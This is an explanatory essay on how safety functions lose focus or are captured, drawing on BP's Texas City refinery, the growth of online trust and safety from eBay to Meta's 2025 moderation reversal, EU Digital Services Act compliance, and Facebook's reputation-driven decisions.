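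At the CSB's urging, BP set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel after its chairman, former US secretary of state James Baker. The panel and its staff interviewed more than 700 people and examined all five of BP's US refineries. They found that BP had emphasised personal safety and made real progress on it. But managers took falling injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable too, which gave them "a false sense of confidence".

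A hypothetical refinery shows how this can happen. It has 40 injuries a year, mostly cuts and falls, and better boots and handrails reduce them to 20. Over the same period, the managers postpone inspections of pipes and valves, and the chance of a major explosion rises from 1 in 200 a year to 1 in 100. The refinery will probably still go decades without an explosion, so the managers won't see the increased risk in their annual figures.

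BP also rewarded managers for the wrong results. Through 2005, the only safety measures in its refineries' business plans were two injury rates. Annual bonuses depended mainly on contracts that set targets for things like profit, production and injuries, but not for process safety. A manager who spent money on testing relief valves would see the cost that year but might never see the benefit.

Earlier deaths at the refinery had been a warning. ICIS's *BP Texas City explosion may lead to major changes in process safety* (2007) quotes the CSB's finding that 23 people had died there in the 30 years before the explosion. BP audited process safety, but the panel was concerned that auditors mainly verified that required management systems existed and did not appear to check whether they worked. In Rae and Provan's terms, the auditors examined the safety work but overlooked the safety of work.

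The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, made a similar mistake. It concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates, according to EHS Today's *CSB* (2007). It made only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, as Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* reports.

Something similar happened on the Deepwater Horizon, a Gulf of Mexico drilling rig that BP had leased from Transocean. An explosion on 20 April 2010 killed 11 workers. Managers from both companies were aboard that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day's work. Transocean later told shareholders that 2010 had been its best year for safety, based largely on its injury rate.

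Raheemy and colleagues classify the use of overall injury rates to judge the risk of death as pure clutter, because the evidence does not support the assumption that one indicates the other. Injury rates may still help a company prevent falls.

### Was Texas City a case of mission creep?

Two of the Baker Panel's findings come close to describing dilution of safety work by added duties. The first is what the panel called "initiative overload". BP's head office had sent the refineries many well-meant programmes, which overloaded their staff and, the panel thought, "may have undermined process safety performance". This finding is tentative because the panel did not measure how many hours the programmes took or what staff neglected as a result.

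The second concerns BP's chief executive, John Browne. MarketWatch (2007) reported that the panel criticised Browne for paying too much attention to environmental issues and too little to safety at the refineries. But the passage it quotes says only that "comparable leadership" on process safety would probably have improved it. That doesn't show that one concern displaced the other, since a chief executive has time for both.

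Cost-cutting is a strong rival explanation. After a series of incidents at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000, a company task force concluded that health, safety, security and the environment had been "unofficially sacrificed to cost reductions". The panel thought the US refineries had the same problem, although it could not establish whether BP had deliberately withheld money from safety projects. It also did not investigate the cause of the explosion, which was the CSB's job. Its report gives good evidence that managers relied on a misleading measure, and much weaker evidence that the safety staff had too many duties.

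### Does clutter cost lives?

Raheemy and colleagues note that serious injuries and deaths in North American construction have stopped falling despite decades of investment in safety systems. In Australia, construction employed 9% of workers in 2023 but had 23% of work-related deaths. If paperwork has grown while the death rate has stayed level, the extra paperwork is probably not saving many lives. But that doesn't mean the paperwork is causing deaths. Companies may have already made the easiest improvements, or deaths might have risen without the added checks.

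Raheemy and colleagues argue that clutter uses up the time and attention needed to plan work and check direct controls, though they accept that nobody has established a direct causal link between clutter and deaths. A direct control is a safeguard against a hazard with enough energy to kill, such as a steel box that holds back the walls of a trench. Earlier research found that fatal and serious accidents in construction mostly happen when a work plan is missing or ignored, or when direct controls are missing or inadequate.

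The argument is weakest in assuming that people would use the time saved by dropping added safety work to prevent deaths. A foreman who gets back seven hours a week might inspect trenches or try to finish the building sooner. A union representative told Lim and colleagues that companies judge site managers on productivity, so the foreman would quite likely try to finish sooner.

Deaths are also too rare for most companies to test the argument by counting them. Suppose a construction company has 10,000 workers and one of them dies at work in an average year. If cutting clutter halved the risk, the company would expect five deaths over the next ten years instead of ten. But even if the cuts had no effect, it would see five or fewer deaths about one time in fifteen by chance. A quicker test would be to count how many deadly hazards on its sites have a working control before and after the cuts.

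Clutter is also different from a wide remit, since a team with a single duty can still spend its week on forms. But the studies of clutter suggest that many safety staff have little time to spare. If they take on a new duty without new colleagues, they may drop a pointless form or a trench inspection to make time for it, depending on who chooses.

### When cutting tasks removes protection

The safety work missing at BP's refineries included paperwork. The Baker Panel found that in some situations nobody was clearly responsible for preparing "management of change" analyses, which are written checks on the hazards a change to the plant might create. A busy engineer can easily see such an analysis as clutter when the change is a small one to a pipe. The panel also found overdue equipment inspections, and audits that reported the same faults again because nobody had fixed the underlying cause.

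Lim and colleagues warn that nobody has properly tested what happens when companies remove tasks that seem useless. Trials have begun to assess which tasks are worth keeping. In 2019 Logan Water, an Australian utility, and its contractor Downer began examining five of their routine controls. Water Source's *Unlocking increased productivity, cost savings and work satisfaction through safety decluttering* reports that the two organisations decided to abandon their pre-task hazard cards and to remove generic content from inductions and pre-start meetings. They also found a lot of clutter in work permits, but concluded that permits are sometimes useful and should be treated with caution.

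A permit can be both wasteful and protective. Raheemy and colleagues describe a permit that needed signatures from four departments, although only one had relevant oversight. The other three signatures may add nothing, but that department's signature could stop a worker from opening a pipe that is still under pressure.

New rules can also protect people. At Texas City, everyone who died was in or near temporary office trailers close to the unit. The CSB recounts that the American Petroleum Institute, an industry body, later issued a standard that bans lightweight wooden trailers from hazardous areas. The ban is physical safety work because it changes where people are during an explosion. The same standard also requires a written safety analysis for every portable building that people occupy.

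## How did trust and safety grow from fraud control into content policy?

Online companies call their safety function trust and safety. It now deals with fraud, abuse and harmful content, from terrorist videos to false claims about vaccines. One of its first tasks was to stop people cheating each other in online auctions.

### eBay, 1995 to 2007

Pierre Omidyar founded the auction site eBay in 1995 and hoped that its users would police themselves. From 1996 they could rate each other publicly, so buyers could warn others about a seller who took their money and sent nothing. *From the virtual community to "Trust and Safety"* (Guarna, 2026) describes Omidyar's ideal as self-governance through mutual surveillance. But ratings didn't refund buyers who had already lost money, and a cheat could start again under a new name.

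eBay hired staff to fill these gaps. They investigated complaints, suspended dishonest sellers, looked for people bidding up their own goods and helped the police with fraud cases. Rob Chesnut, a former federal prosecutor who joined in 1999, built a department called Trust and Safety.

Meg Whitman became eBay's chief executive in 1998, and the company went public that September. Its shares were expected to trade at $18 but reached $53.50 in one day, according to eBay's *Our History*. Whitman wanted a "well-lit marketplace" that the company would regulate centrally. Guarna argues that trust and safety arose to adapt eBay to the pressures of being a public, multinational corporation. It also reconciled Whitman's vision with Omidyar's, because the company could present its control of users as protection of the community.

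Preventing fraud mostly protected users and revenue together, because a cheated buyer may never come back. But eBay also banned gun sales in 1999 and most Nazi items in 2001. It was expanding in countries such as France and Germany, which restrict sales of Nazi items. A collector who orders a Nazi medal and receives one has not been cheated, so eBay's staff now had to decide which honest trades to allow. Other large platforms later adopted eBay's approach.

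### How Section 230 left the remit open

In 1995 a New York court ruled that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable as a publisher for a user's post, partly because it moderated its message boards. Under that reasoning, a service that removed nothing would have faced less legal risk. Congress overrode the ruling in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act.

Section 230 protects platforms in two main ways. It does not treat a platform as the publisher of what its users post. If someone posts a damaging lie about a dentist, the dentist can sue the writer but usually not the platform. It also protects a platform from liability for removing, in good faith, material it considers objectionable. These protections do not cover federal crimes or copyright, and since 2018 they have had an exception for sex trafficking.

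Jackson (2025), in *Is Trust & Safety Dead, or Just Evolving?*, points out that Section 230 does not specify how platforms should moderate. A platform could leave up almost all legal speech or ban most of it. The remit of its trust and safety team therefore depended heavily on who was pressuring the company.

Europe went further in 2000 with the E-Commerce Directive, which protected platforms only if they removed illegal content quickly once they knew about it. Companies created many trust and safety teams partly to comply with such laws, and some teams are still close to the legal department, according to *The Evolution of Trust & Safety*, a history from the Trust & Safety Professional Association.

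### From spam to health misinformation

Before the early 2000s almost no technology company had a dedicated trust and safety team. Trust and safety duties then accumulated in roughly the following order, though they overlapped.

| Harm | Who pressed for action | What companies added |
|---|---|---|
| Spam and phishing | Users with full inboxes | Filters and limits on creating accounts in bulk |
| Child sexual abuse material | Governments, police and child protection groups | Image matching and reports to the authorities |
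| Harassment | Users and journalists | Blocking, reporting tools and rules against abuse |
| Terrorism | Governments and advertisers | Specialist investigators and shared databases of known videos |
| Election misinformation | Journalists and the US Congress | Outside fact-checkers and searches for covert foreign accounts |
| Health misinformation | Governments and doctors | Bans on particular false claims and links to official advice |

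The main problem with child abuse material was finding it. In 2009 Microsoft developed PhotoDNA, which turns an image into a numerical fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images (Alice's *The History of Trust and Safety*). US law requires platforms to report this material when they learn of it, but not to search for it.

Staff needed a similar tool for terrorist videos. A trust and safety worker interviewed for *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From* (Shulruff and Menking, 2026) recalled the execution videos that the Islamic State group released in 2014 and 2015. As soon as staff took down one copy, someone uploaded another. Even a thousand people could not have kept up, so the team asked its engineers for a tool to find every copy of a video so that staff could remove them in bulk. Advertisers also pressed for action. In 2017, several large brands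 withdrew from YouTube after journalists found their advertisements beside extremist videos.

Harassment had become a commercial problem by early 2015, when Twitter's chief executive admitted to staff that the company handled abuse badly and was losing users because of it. After the 2016 US election, journalists and members of Congress exposed Russian operatives posing as Americans online. Facebook brought in outside fact-checkers and built a civic integrity team to deal with threats to elections.

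The most difficult judgements were about COVID-19. Software can check whether a picture matches a known one, but deciding whether a claim about a new virus is false takes expertise, and the evidence may change. In February 2021 Facebook banned posts claiming that the virus was man-made. It lifted the ban in May, as scientists and the US government reconsidered whether the virus could have come from a laboratory.

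*The Evolution of Trust and Safety* (Citron and Waldman, 2026) reports that by the mid-2010s the largest social media companies had hundreds of employees and thousands of contractors in trust and safety. Their work came to resemble a court's. According to Lawfare, Twitter's staff agonised over whether a decision was consistent with earlier ones.

Most of these additions pass two of the four tests for justified growth, because the harms were real and companies usually announced their new rules. Additions that deal with disputed facts have a harder time passing the test of skill. It is unclear whether the additions pass the test of cost, because departments grew along with their duties and there is little evidence on what fraud teams gained or lost. Fraud persisted. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity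 Reports, H1 2026* (2026). The company was only then beginning to publish data on its work against scams.

### Meta's reversal in January 2025

On 7 January 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to the White House, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a retreat from some of these duties. In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, Zuckerberg (2025) said it was time to return to the company's roots in free expression and complained that governments and established media had "pushed to censor more and more". In a post reproduced in Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that the company wanted to "undo the mission creep that has made our rules too restrictive".

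Meta loosened its content rules, especially on immigration and gender, and required more confidence that a post broke the remaining rules before removing it. It searched less actively for less severe violations, relying more on users to report them, but kept searching for illegal and high-severity content. It also replaced its fact-checking programme in the United States with Community Notes, which let users add context to each other's posts.

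Kaplan's main evidence was the number of errors. In December 2024 Meta was removing millions of posts a day. Excluding large spam attacks, it estimated that one or two in every ten removals might have been mistakes, meaning that its rules allowed the post.

Kaplan used "mission creep" to complain that wider rules had restricted users' speech. So far, this history has used the term for a different problem, that wider rules took staff away from fraud and child abuse. The two problems can occur together. An error rate is evidence of the first, but to show the second we would need to know how investigators' working hours had changed.

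### What Meta's figures show

The first results came in May 2025, when Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) stated that US enforcement mistakes had halved since the previous quarter. Meta also acted on less content in a range of policy areas, and found a smaller share of it before users reported it. By August the fall in US mistakes had passed 75%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

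Social Media Today objected that a company that removes much less content will naturally make fewer mistakes. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts a week, and 15% of those removals, or 150, are mistakes. It then cuts removals to 400 a week, of which 9%, or 36, are mistakes. Mistakes have fallen by 76%, but the platform now correctly removes 364 harmful posts a week instead of 850.

The error rate is therefore a better guide. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave its first worldwide figures: more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. In the latest figures, for the first half of 2026, the averages were around 91% and 92% (Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026)). This is probably an improvement on the older, rough estimate of one or two mistakes in ten, but a much smaller one than the 75% fall suggests.

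Meta measures harmful content by its prevalence, the share of all content views that show something against its rules. It reported little change in most categories. The clearest exception was violent and graphic content on Facebook.

| Period | Share of views | Meta's explanation of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | (before the new policy) |
| Early 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the work to reduce mistakes |
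| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for reviewers, which affected how they labelled samples |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

The latest rate is about three times the rate before the policy changed. It is hard to say how much of the increase is real, because a change in labelling can raise the figure without anyone seeing more violence. But Meta accepted that its effort to reduce mistakes contributed to the rise in the first half of 2025. Other categories changed less. Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% of views in early 2025. Nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% between late 2025 and mid-2026, after Meta began using language models to find what its other systems had missed.

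Another weakness of prevalence is that it counts only views of content that breaks the current rules. If a company decides to allow an insult, views of that insult drop out of the figure. The prevalence of hateful conduct could therefore have stayed flat after January 2025 even if users saw more posts that the old rules would have banned.

Enforcement against the gravest harm, child sexual exploitation, does not seem to have shrunk. Meta's reports to the US clearing house for such cases rose from over 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2025 to over 2.6 million in the fourth. In the first half of 2026, Meta acted on 33.2 million pieces of child sexual exploitation content and found more than 97% of them before anyone reported them, according to The New Indian Express' *5.3 million child exploitation content pieces acted on in India* (2026). The rise in reports could reflect better detection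 or more abuse, so it does not on its own prove that children are safer.

Outside groups found a steep rise in abuse of politicians. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which campaigns against online abuse, examined nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress, 50 from each party. It compared the six months before the change with the six months after. *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* (Security Management, 2026) reports that abusive comments rose from 24,000 to 78,000 and violent threats from 1,800 to 7,600. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, had earlier found a nearly fivefold increase in antisemitic harassment of Jewish members of Congress (ADL, 2025).

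Meta answered that the prevalence of hateful conduct "did not increase throughout 2025" (The Star's *Watchdog*, 2026). Both claims could be true, since comments to politicians are a tiny part of what people see on Facebook, and the rules on hateful conduct had changed. The CCDH classified the comments with language models that were about 79% accurate (Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*), so the exact totals are doubtful, although a steady error rate would not by itself produce a fourfold rise. A bigger problem is that a new president took office in the same month. Comparing Facebook with another platform over the same period would help separate the effect of Meta's policy from that of a more heated political climate.

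### Overreach, surrender or a correction?

Supporters of the change thought Meta had been policing legitimate political speech. In *Embracing Expression at Meta Requires Changes that Transcend Politics*, Inserra (2025) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, praises both the looser rules and the effort to reduce errors. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, noted that the changes closely matched its own recommendations. The short-lived ban on claims about the origin of COVID-19 supports their case, because it suppressed a question serious people were still asking.

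Critics thought Meta had abandoned people at risk to please the new administration. Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025) argues that Meta created exceptions for hate speech against women, immigrants and transgender people to win Trump's favour. OpenGlobalRights' *Zuckerberg's "updated" recipe for Meta* predicts that weaker rules and filters will encourage violence both online and offline. Zuckerberg had given critics some grounds for suspicion when he said in the same video that he planned to work with Trump against what he called censorship by foreign governments.

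The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, saw merit in both views. EFF (2025) agreed that Meta had over-moderated for years and suppressed valuable speech, including posts by LGBTQ+ people. But it found the plan to move content teams from California to Texas, supposedly to reduce concern about bias, "more political than practical". It later said that the revised hate speech rules were also concerning.

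The third reading, a reasonable correction made for political reasons, fits some of the changes better than others. Raising the confidence required for a removal corrects errors, whatever the motive. Allowing an insult that the rules used to ban does not correct an error, because the old removals were right under the old rules. That change was a decision about which harms Meta would try to prevent, and Meta's figures on mistakes cannot justify it. Searching less for bullying falls in between, because it spares some innocent posts but leaves more victims to report the abuse themselves.

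### From protection to paperwork

Europe wrote some trust and safety duties into law while politics was loosening others in the United States. The Digital Services Act (DSA), passed in 2022, requires platforms to explain removals, hear appeals and let users report illegal content. Platforms with more than 45 million users in the European Union must also assess each year how their services might contribute to harms such as illegal content or damage to children's wellbeing. They must act on the risks they find, pay for an independent audit and have a compliance department with direct access to the board. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

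Danielle Citron and Ari Waldman, two American law professors, argue that such laws are changing the character of trust and safety. Citron advised technology companies for years, and Waldman studied, as an outsider, how they turn legal requirements into routine procedures. Citron and Waldman accept that companies have dismissed staff and removed safety features, but they don't think the field is collapsing. Safety specialists try to make a platform safer, while compliance specialists try to satisfy the law. Both aims may lead to the same decisions, but they warn that focusing on compliance invites "creative lawyering and avoidance".

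The sociologist Lauren Edelman described a similar process in employment. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left much unclear about what employers had to do. Employers set up equal opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures. Some of these reduced discrimination and others changed little, but all of them looked like compliance. Judges also needed a way to tell whether an employer had obeyed the law, and they increasingly accepted the existence of these structures as evidence that it had, so employers helped define their own legal duties.

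Symbolic compliance means visibly obeying a law without achieving its purpose. A video platform might write a 200-page assessment of the risk that its recommendations lead teenagers to self-harm videos, pass the audit and leave the recommendations unchanged. In Rae and Provan's terms, the assessment would be demonstrated safety work.

Some evidence fits this account. In 2026 Meta moved its integrity reports from a quarterly to a half-yearly schedule to match its DSA reports, so the public now waits longer for figures the company used to publish voluntarily. The Commission's first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X (formerly Twitter) in December 2025, was for misleading blue ticks, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers, rather than a failure to control harmful posts. But enforcement is still developing. In 2026 regulators have been testing companies' risk assessments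 and have turned to children's safety and addictive design, according to Sarah K (2026), in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, on the CCDH's website.

Jackson, who investigated the role of social media for the congressional inquiry into the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, thinks Citron and Waldman blame the wrong cause. Jackson argues that hate speech, faked nude images and AI-generated spam have spread recently because companies seem not to care about the consequences, not because they focus too much on compliance. Public pressure and the threat of regulation had supported many of the field's earlier achievements. Jackson also notes that Citron and Waldman's own proposal, to make platforms adopt procedures for reporting and removing cyberstalking and intimate images, would create paperwork too.

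Trust and safety workers also disagree. Matheus Bevilacqua, who had worked in the field at Uber and Zoom, told Platformer in *Trust and safety workers on why they're not speaking out* (2025) that companies now often ask for the minimum that will avoid a fine. Another worker, at a large platform, preferred the DSA to relying on a company's goodwill. The worker said it would "raise the floor" without lowering the ceiling, whereas the earlier idealism "did not work".

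The worker's argument is persuasive where the law names a real harm and someone checks the result. Employees told Platformer in 2025 that new laws had finally forced their companies to take child safety seriously. A company can quickly drop a voluntary duty, as Meta did with fact-checking in the United States. In Europe, by contrast, Meta was still evaluating how the January 2025 practices should apply to its products, according to its report under the EU's disinformation code, updated in June 2026 (Meta, 2026).

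But the law can also impose duties that protect a government more than its citizens. In India, Meta restricted 5.44 million pieces of content in the first half of 2026, a 131-fold increase, after the government tightened its rules and Meta automated its compliance (Fathima Zahra H (2026), in *Meta's content restrictions in India surge 131-Fold to 54.4 Lakh*). Some of that content may be harmful, but we can't determine how much from the number of restrictions.

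### What trust and safety staff say about their work

In 2025 Moran and colleagues published interviews with 20 trust and safety professionals from gaming, marketplace and AI companies, conducted after the layoffs of 2022 and 2023. According to Shulruff and Menking's summary, disturbing material, insecure jobs and public misunderstanding harmed the staff's wellbeing. The staff also struggled with rules whose wording did not fit real cases, and they depended on other teams to get things done.

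Shulruff and Menking's study in the *Journal of Online Trust and Safety* draws on 47 interviews from June 2023 to July 2024, mostly with current or former managers or directors. The interviewees' most common motive by far was to protect people. But they described having heavy responsibility and limited authority, and said colleagues saw them as a cost or as the people who block new products. Some expected regulation, automation and outside vendors to leave less room for judgement. One said that layoffs affected every department but trust and safety was "usually really gutted".

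These findings cover motives and working conditions, not how well the teams protected anyone. The researchers recruited participants at professional events and through referrals from other participants. All but two still worked in the technology sector, so people who had left in disgust are probably missing from the sample. The interviews also ended before Meta's reversal.

Denyer Willis, by contrast, interviewed 64 trust and safety professionals for an earlier study and concluded in 2023 that they were primarily oriented towards protecting their companies. The two conclusions could both be right if people join to protect users and then find that they can act only where this also suits their employer. One of Shulruff and Menking's interviewees had believed that the team was improving society, but came to think that the company supported this only "as long as it benefited the business".

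## How can concern for reputation take over a safety function?

In June 2004 Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, warned an audience of accountants that their profession might be becoming preoccupied with risks to itself. An auditor checks a company's accounts so that investors can rely on them. If the auditor misses false accounts, investors lose money, and the auditor may also face a lawsuit, a fine or public disgrace. *The Risk Management of Everything* (Power, 2004) calls false accounts the primary risk and the auditor's own losses the secondary risk. In a safety function, the primary risk is harm to the workers, users or public it exists to protect.

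### How auditors came to manage their own risks

Auditors originally used "audit risk" for two dangers: that a client's business or controls would produce wrong figures, and that the auditor's checks would miss them. Audit firms later added a third, the danger to themselves, and took more care over which clients to accept. This is sensible for any one firm, but turning away a client with a dubious chief executive only moves the problem, because the client still needs an auditor. Accountants have a monopoly on audits because somebody has to make difficult judgements about such companies. Power worries that the whole profession will become defensive at once.

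Power dates the management of reputation to 1995, when Shell tried to dispose of the Brent Spar, an old oil storage buoy, at sea. Shell had calculated that this would do the least environmental harm. Campaigners disagreed, drivers boycotted its petrol stations, particularly in Germany, and the company lost money. Shell gave up the plan and carried out a sweeping internal review. Power thinks Shell had failed to explain itself. But if Shell's calculation was right, it also chose a worse option for the environment to protect its reputation.

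The collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal suggested that a few employees could bring down a whole organisation. Auditors traditionally set aside errors too small to matter, a test they call materiality. This test is hard to apply to reputation, because newspapers and courts can turn a minor fine into a crisis, and managers can't predict which one. Almost anything might damage a reputation, so managers who want to protect it have to monitor nearly all of the organisation's work.

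Organizations protect their reputations with written procedures that make someone responsible for each risk and leave a trail of documents. Staff then worry about being seen to break a procedure, which distracts them from the original danger. In Power's view, staff are not to blame. Anyone who stops keeping defensive records will be badly exposed when something goes wrong, so nobody has a reason to stop first.

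Power supports this argument with examples but does not measure how much effort moved from one kind of risk to the other. He calls his reading of 20 years of accountancy magazines "impressionistic". Power, Scheytt and colleagues (2009) later looked at English universities in *Reputational risk as a logic of organizing in late modernity*. They argue that outside bodies create reputational risk by evaluating and ranking universities, and that universities respond by changing their practices and managing their assets more defensively. A university can fall in a ranking without teaching any worse, so its managers have a reason to attend to whatever the ranking measures.

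### What follows for a safety team

Applying Power's theory to safety departments takes some inference, because he was not writing about them. In a shorter article, *Risky business* in Accountancy Age, he adds that control systems tend to favour known, measurable risks. The table separates what he reports from what his theory implies.

| Effect | What Power reports or predicts | Inference for a safety team |
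|---|---|---|
| Visible harms outrank severe but invisible ones | Controls favour known, measurable risks | Staff work on harms that outsiders can see |
| Small embarrassments gain priority | A minor fine can have large repercussions | An awkward incident that hurt nobody takes up senior staff's week |
| People write records for their own defence | Auditors will use standard, uninformative wording | Risk assessments show that the team did its duty, but don't help anyone decide what to fix |
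| People soften or hold back unwelcome findings | University references for students have become blander, and experts hide their opinions behind disclaimers | Engineers tone down warnings, or managers don't commission the study |

Softening a safety team's findings can do a lot of damage. Suppose an engineer writes that a valve will probably fail within five years, and a lawyer changes this to "valve performance may merit further review". The manager who sets the maintenance budget reads only the second version. The new wording reduces the company's legal risk, but it also makes the manager less likely to fund a repair. Employers responded to bland student references by hiring consultants to check applicants, but a manager who doesn't know that a warning was softened has no reason to get a second opinion.

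### Who decided what stayed on Facebook

Facebook is a useful test because Frances Haugen, a former product manager there, disclosed thousands of its internal documents in 2021. According to NPR (2021), she alleged that they showed leaders repeatedly putting the company's "image and profitability" ahead of the public good. Of these two motives, only the first is a concern for reputation.

Facebook had a team that wrote the rules on content and a public policy team that dealt with governments and politicians. In September 2020, an employee asked for a "firewall" between political considerations and decisions about posts, according to *Employees pleaded with Facebook to stop letting politicians bend rules*, a Financial Times report on Facebook documents, published in The Irish Times. In December, another employee wrote that public policy staff blocked removals that could harm "powerful political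 actors". Public policy staff had also won exemptions for publishers who were "sensitive" or likely to retaliate. In the United States, these publishers seemed to be almost all conservative. Senior executives, and sometimes Mark Zuckerberg, made the final decision on prominent posts.

Joel Kaplan, who then led the public policy team, said he had "consistently pushed for fair treatment of all publishers" and that no list exempted publishers from the rules on misinformation. A former executive said Zuckerberg wanted "unimpeachable neutrality". But a former integrity staffer, who worked on reducing harmful content, thought the company's leaders cared more about appearing unbiased than about being unbiased.

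Researchers complained too. One wrote when resigning that the company had "prematurely stifled or severely constrained" well-supported safeguards, often because it feared how the public and policy stakeholders would respond (*Joel Kaplan's Policy Team Sways Big Facebook Decisions Like Alex Jones Ban*). These accounts come from employees, some of whom had lost arguments about the decisions they describe, but several people complained independently about the same arrangement.

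Congressional staff investigating the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 similarly concluded in a draft report, *Social Media & the January 6th Attack on the U.S. Capitol* (2023), that Facebook's failures before the attack were due more to fear of angering Republican politicians than to the pursuit of user engagement. After the 2020 election, users formed hundreds of "Stop the Steal" groups around the false claim that Donald Trump had won. According to the draft, senior staff advised the company to study such claims, but it declined because leaders feared that taking the problem seriously would "only create momentum and expectation for action". This is close to the last effect in the table, because the company avoided any unwelcome findings by not commissioning the study.

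Some evidence also suggests that Facebook gave priority to the most visible harms. In the House January 6th Committee's *Continued Interview of Frances Haugen* (2021), Haugen said that the company concentrated on single posts that reached huge audiences. By her account, a post seen tens of thousands of times did not count as important, even if hundreds of similar posts were spreading through the same network. She recalled that misinformation aimed at particular communities was two or three times as large in total as the viral kind. An internal review of Stop the Steal also found that an early focus on individual violations had made staff miss the harm in the wider network. Concern for reputation may not be the cause, however, since a single viral post is also easier to find than a network of small ones.

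### A second review for important users

Facebook's cross-check system gave some well-known users extra protection. When one of these users posted something that seemed to break the rules, it stayed up until more reviewers had examined it, while similar posts by most other users came down at once. Jeff Horwitz of The Wall Street Journal, whose reporting exposed the system, said the system's premise was never to fight publicly with anyone "influential enough to do you harm" (NPR's *The Facebook Papers*).

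Facebook said it had built the system for a different reason, to prevent mistaken removals, such as those of posts by journalists reporting on violence (Clegg, 2021, *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System*). Mistaken removals are a real problem, because the company was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day in 2021, and even a 1% error rate would mean a million mistakes a day.

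The Oversight Board, which Facebook set up to review its content decisions, accepted that mistakes at this scale were a problem. But in December 2022 it found that cross-check appeared "more directly structured to satisfy business concerns". Business partners and government leaders had a clear way onto the lists, while journalists and civil society groups did not. Decisions on listed users' posts took more than five days on average, so harmful posts stayed up while they were spreading fastest. One would also expect the company to track whether a system built to prevent errors made decisions more accurate, but it could not show that it did.

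Meta, formerly Facebook, agreed to carry out 11 of the board's 32 recommendations in full and 15 in part. It rejected five and was still assessing one. It had already made all users' posts eligible for a second review.

### The break-up of the civic integrity team

Before the 2020 US election, Facebook's civic integrity team prepared 63 emergency measures, which staff called "break the glass" measures. They included slowing the spread of links from unknown websites and freezing comments in groups with a lot of hateful or violent speech. The measures also slowed the platform's growth, which caused friction with other teams.

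On 2 December 2020 Facebook announced that it would dissolve the team and move its roughly 300 people into a larger organisation under Guy Rosen, its vice president for integrity. The Information's *Facebook Splits Up Unit At Center of Contested Election Decisions* (2020) reported this from internal memos. The team's head, Samidh Chakrabarti, was on leave and expected to look for another role.

Facebook said it made the change to spread the team's lessons through the company. Haugen thought the change held back safety work at a critical moment. The congressional staff found documents suggesting that managers had planned it for months and that Chakrabarti had commented on proposals, so it probably wasn't a sudden reaction to the election result.

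Brian Fishman, who ran Facebook's policy on terrorists and hate groups, offered a more ordinary explanation for the breakup of the civic integrity team in the House January 6th Committee's *Interview of Brian Fishman* (2022). The team had its own engineers, so it could build things without asking other teams, and some of those teams thought it didn't cooperate enough. He also said that technology companies love to reorganise. Fishman called his account of the friction "effectively, hearsay", but the evidence that Facebook broke up the team to protect its image is no stronger. If that was the aim, it failed, because Haugen recalls in Tech Policy Press' *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen and WSJ Reporter Jeff Horwitz Reflect* that she first contacted Horwitz on the day Facebook announced the breakup.

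The company also switched off at least 34 of the 63 emergency measures after 8 December. On that day, an employee noticed that the company had mistakenly turned off three measures too early, including the freeze on comments. According to the *Social Media & the January 6th Attack on the U.S. Capitol* draft, the company left them off because they were "not likely to be obvious" and it was not "worth the risk". If this meant that outsiders would not notice, the company was weighing the secondary risk, because how obvious a safeguard is has no bearing on whether it prevents violence.

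Facebook denied that ending the measures caused the attack. It said it had followed signals from its platform and law enforcement, and that the measures it needed "remained in place through February" (CBS News' *Facebook's response to 60 Minutes' report, "The Facebook Whistleblower"*). The congressional draft partly supports this. Metrics for violent incitement had returned to pre-election levels by early December, and Facebook never resumed recommending political groups. But Facebook reinstated the freeze on comments only after the attack, which suggests that it had still needed the freeze.

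Fishman's interview suggests an honest mistake. He was worried about 6 January mostly because of posts on other sites, while the staff who decided when to end the measures looked mainly at Facebook. A team with no concern for reputation could have made the same mistake.

### Profit, and pressure in the other direction

Some of Facebook's decisions had more to do with business than with image. In 2018 it changed its News Feed to favour "meaningful social interactions". *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes a points system in which, before other adjustments, a like earned one point and a significant comment earned 30, even if the comment was furious. Researchers warned that this rewarded outrage. In April 2020 the integrity staff proposed a wider fix, but according to an internal memo, Zuckerberg would not launch it if there was "a material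 tradeoff" with meaningful social interactions.

That is still capture, but it needs a different remedy, because keeping public policy staff out of decisions on posts would not have changed Zuckerberg's answer.

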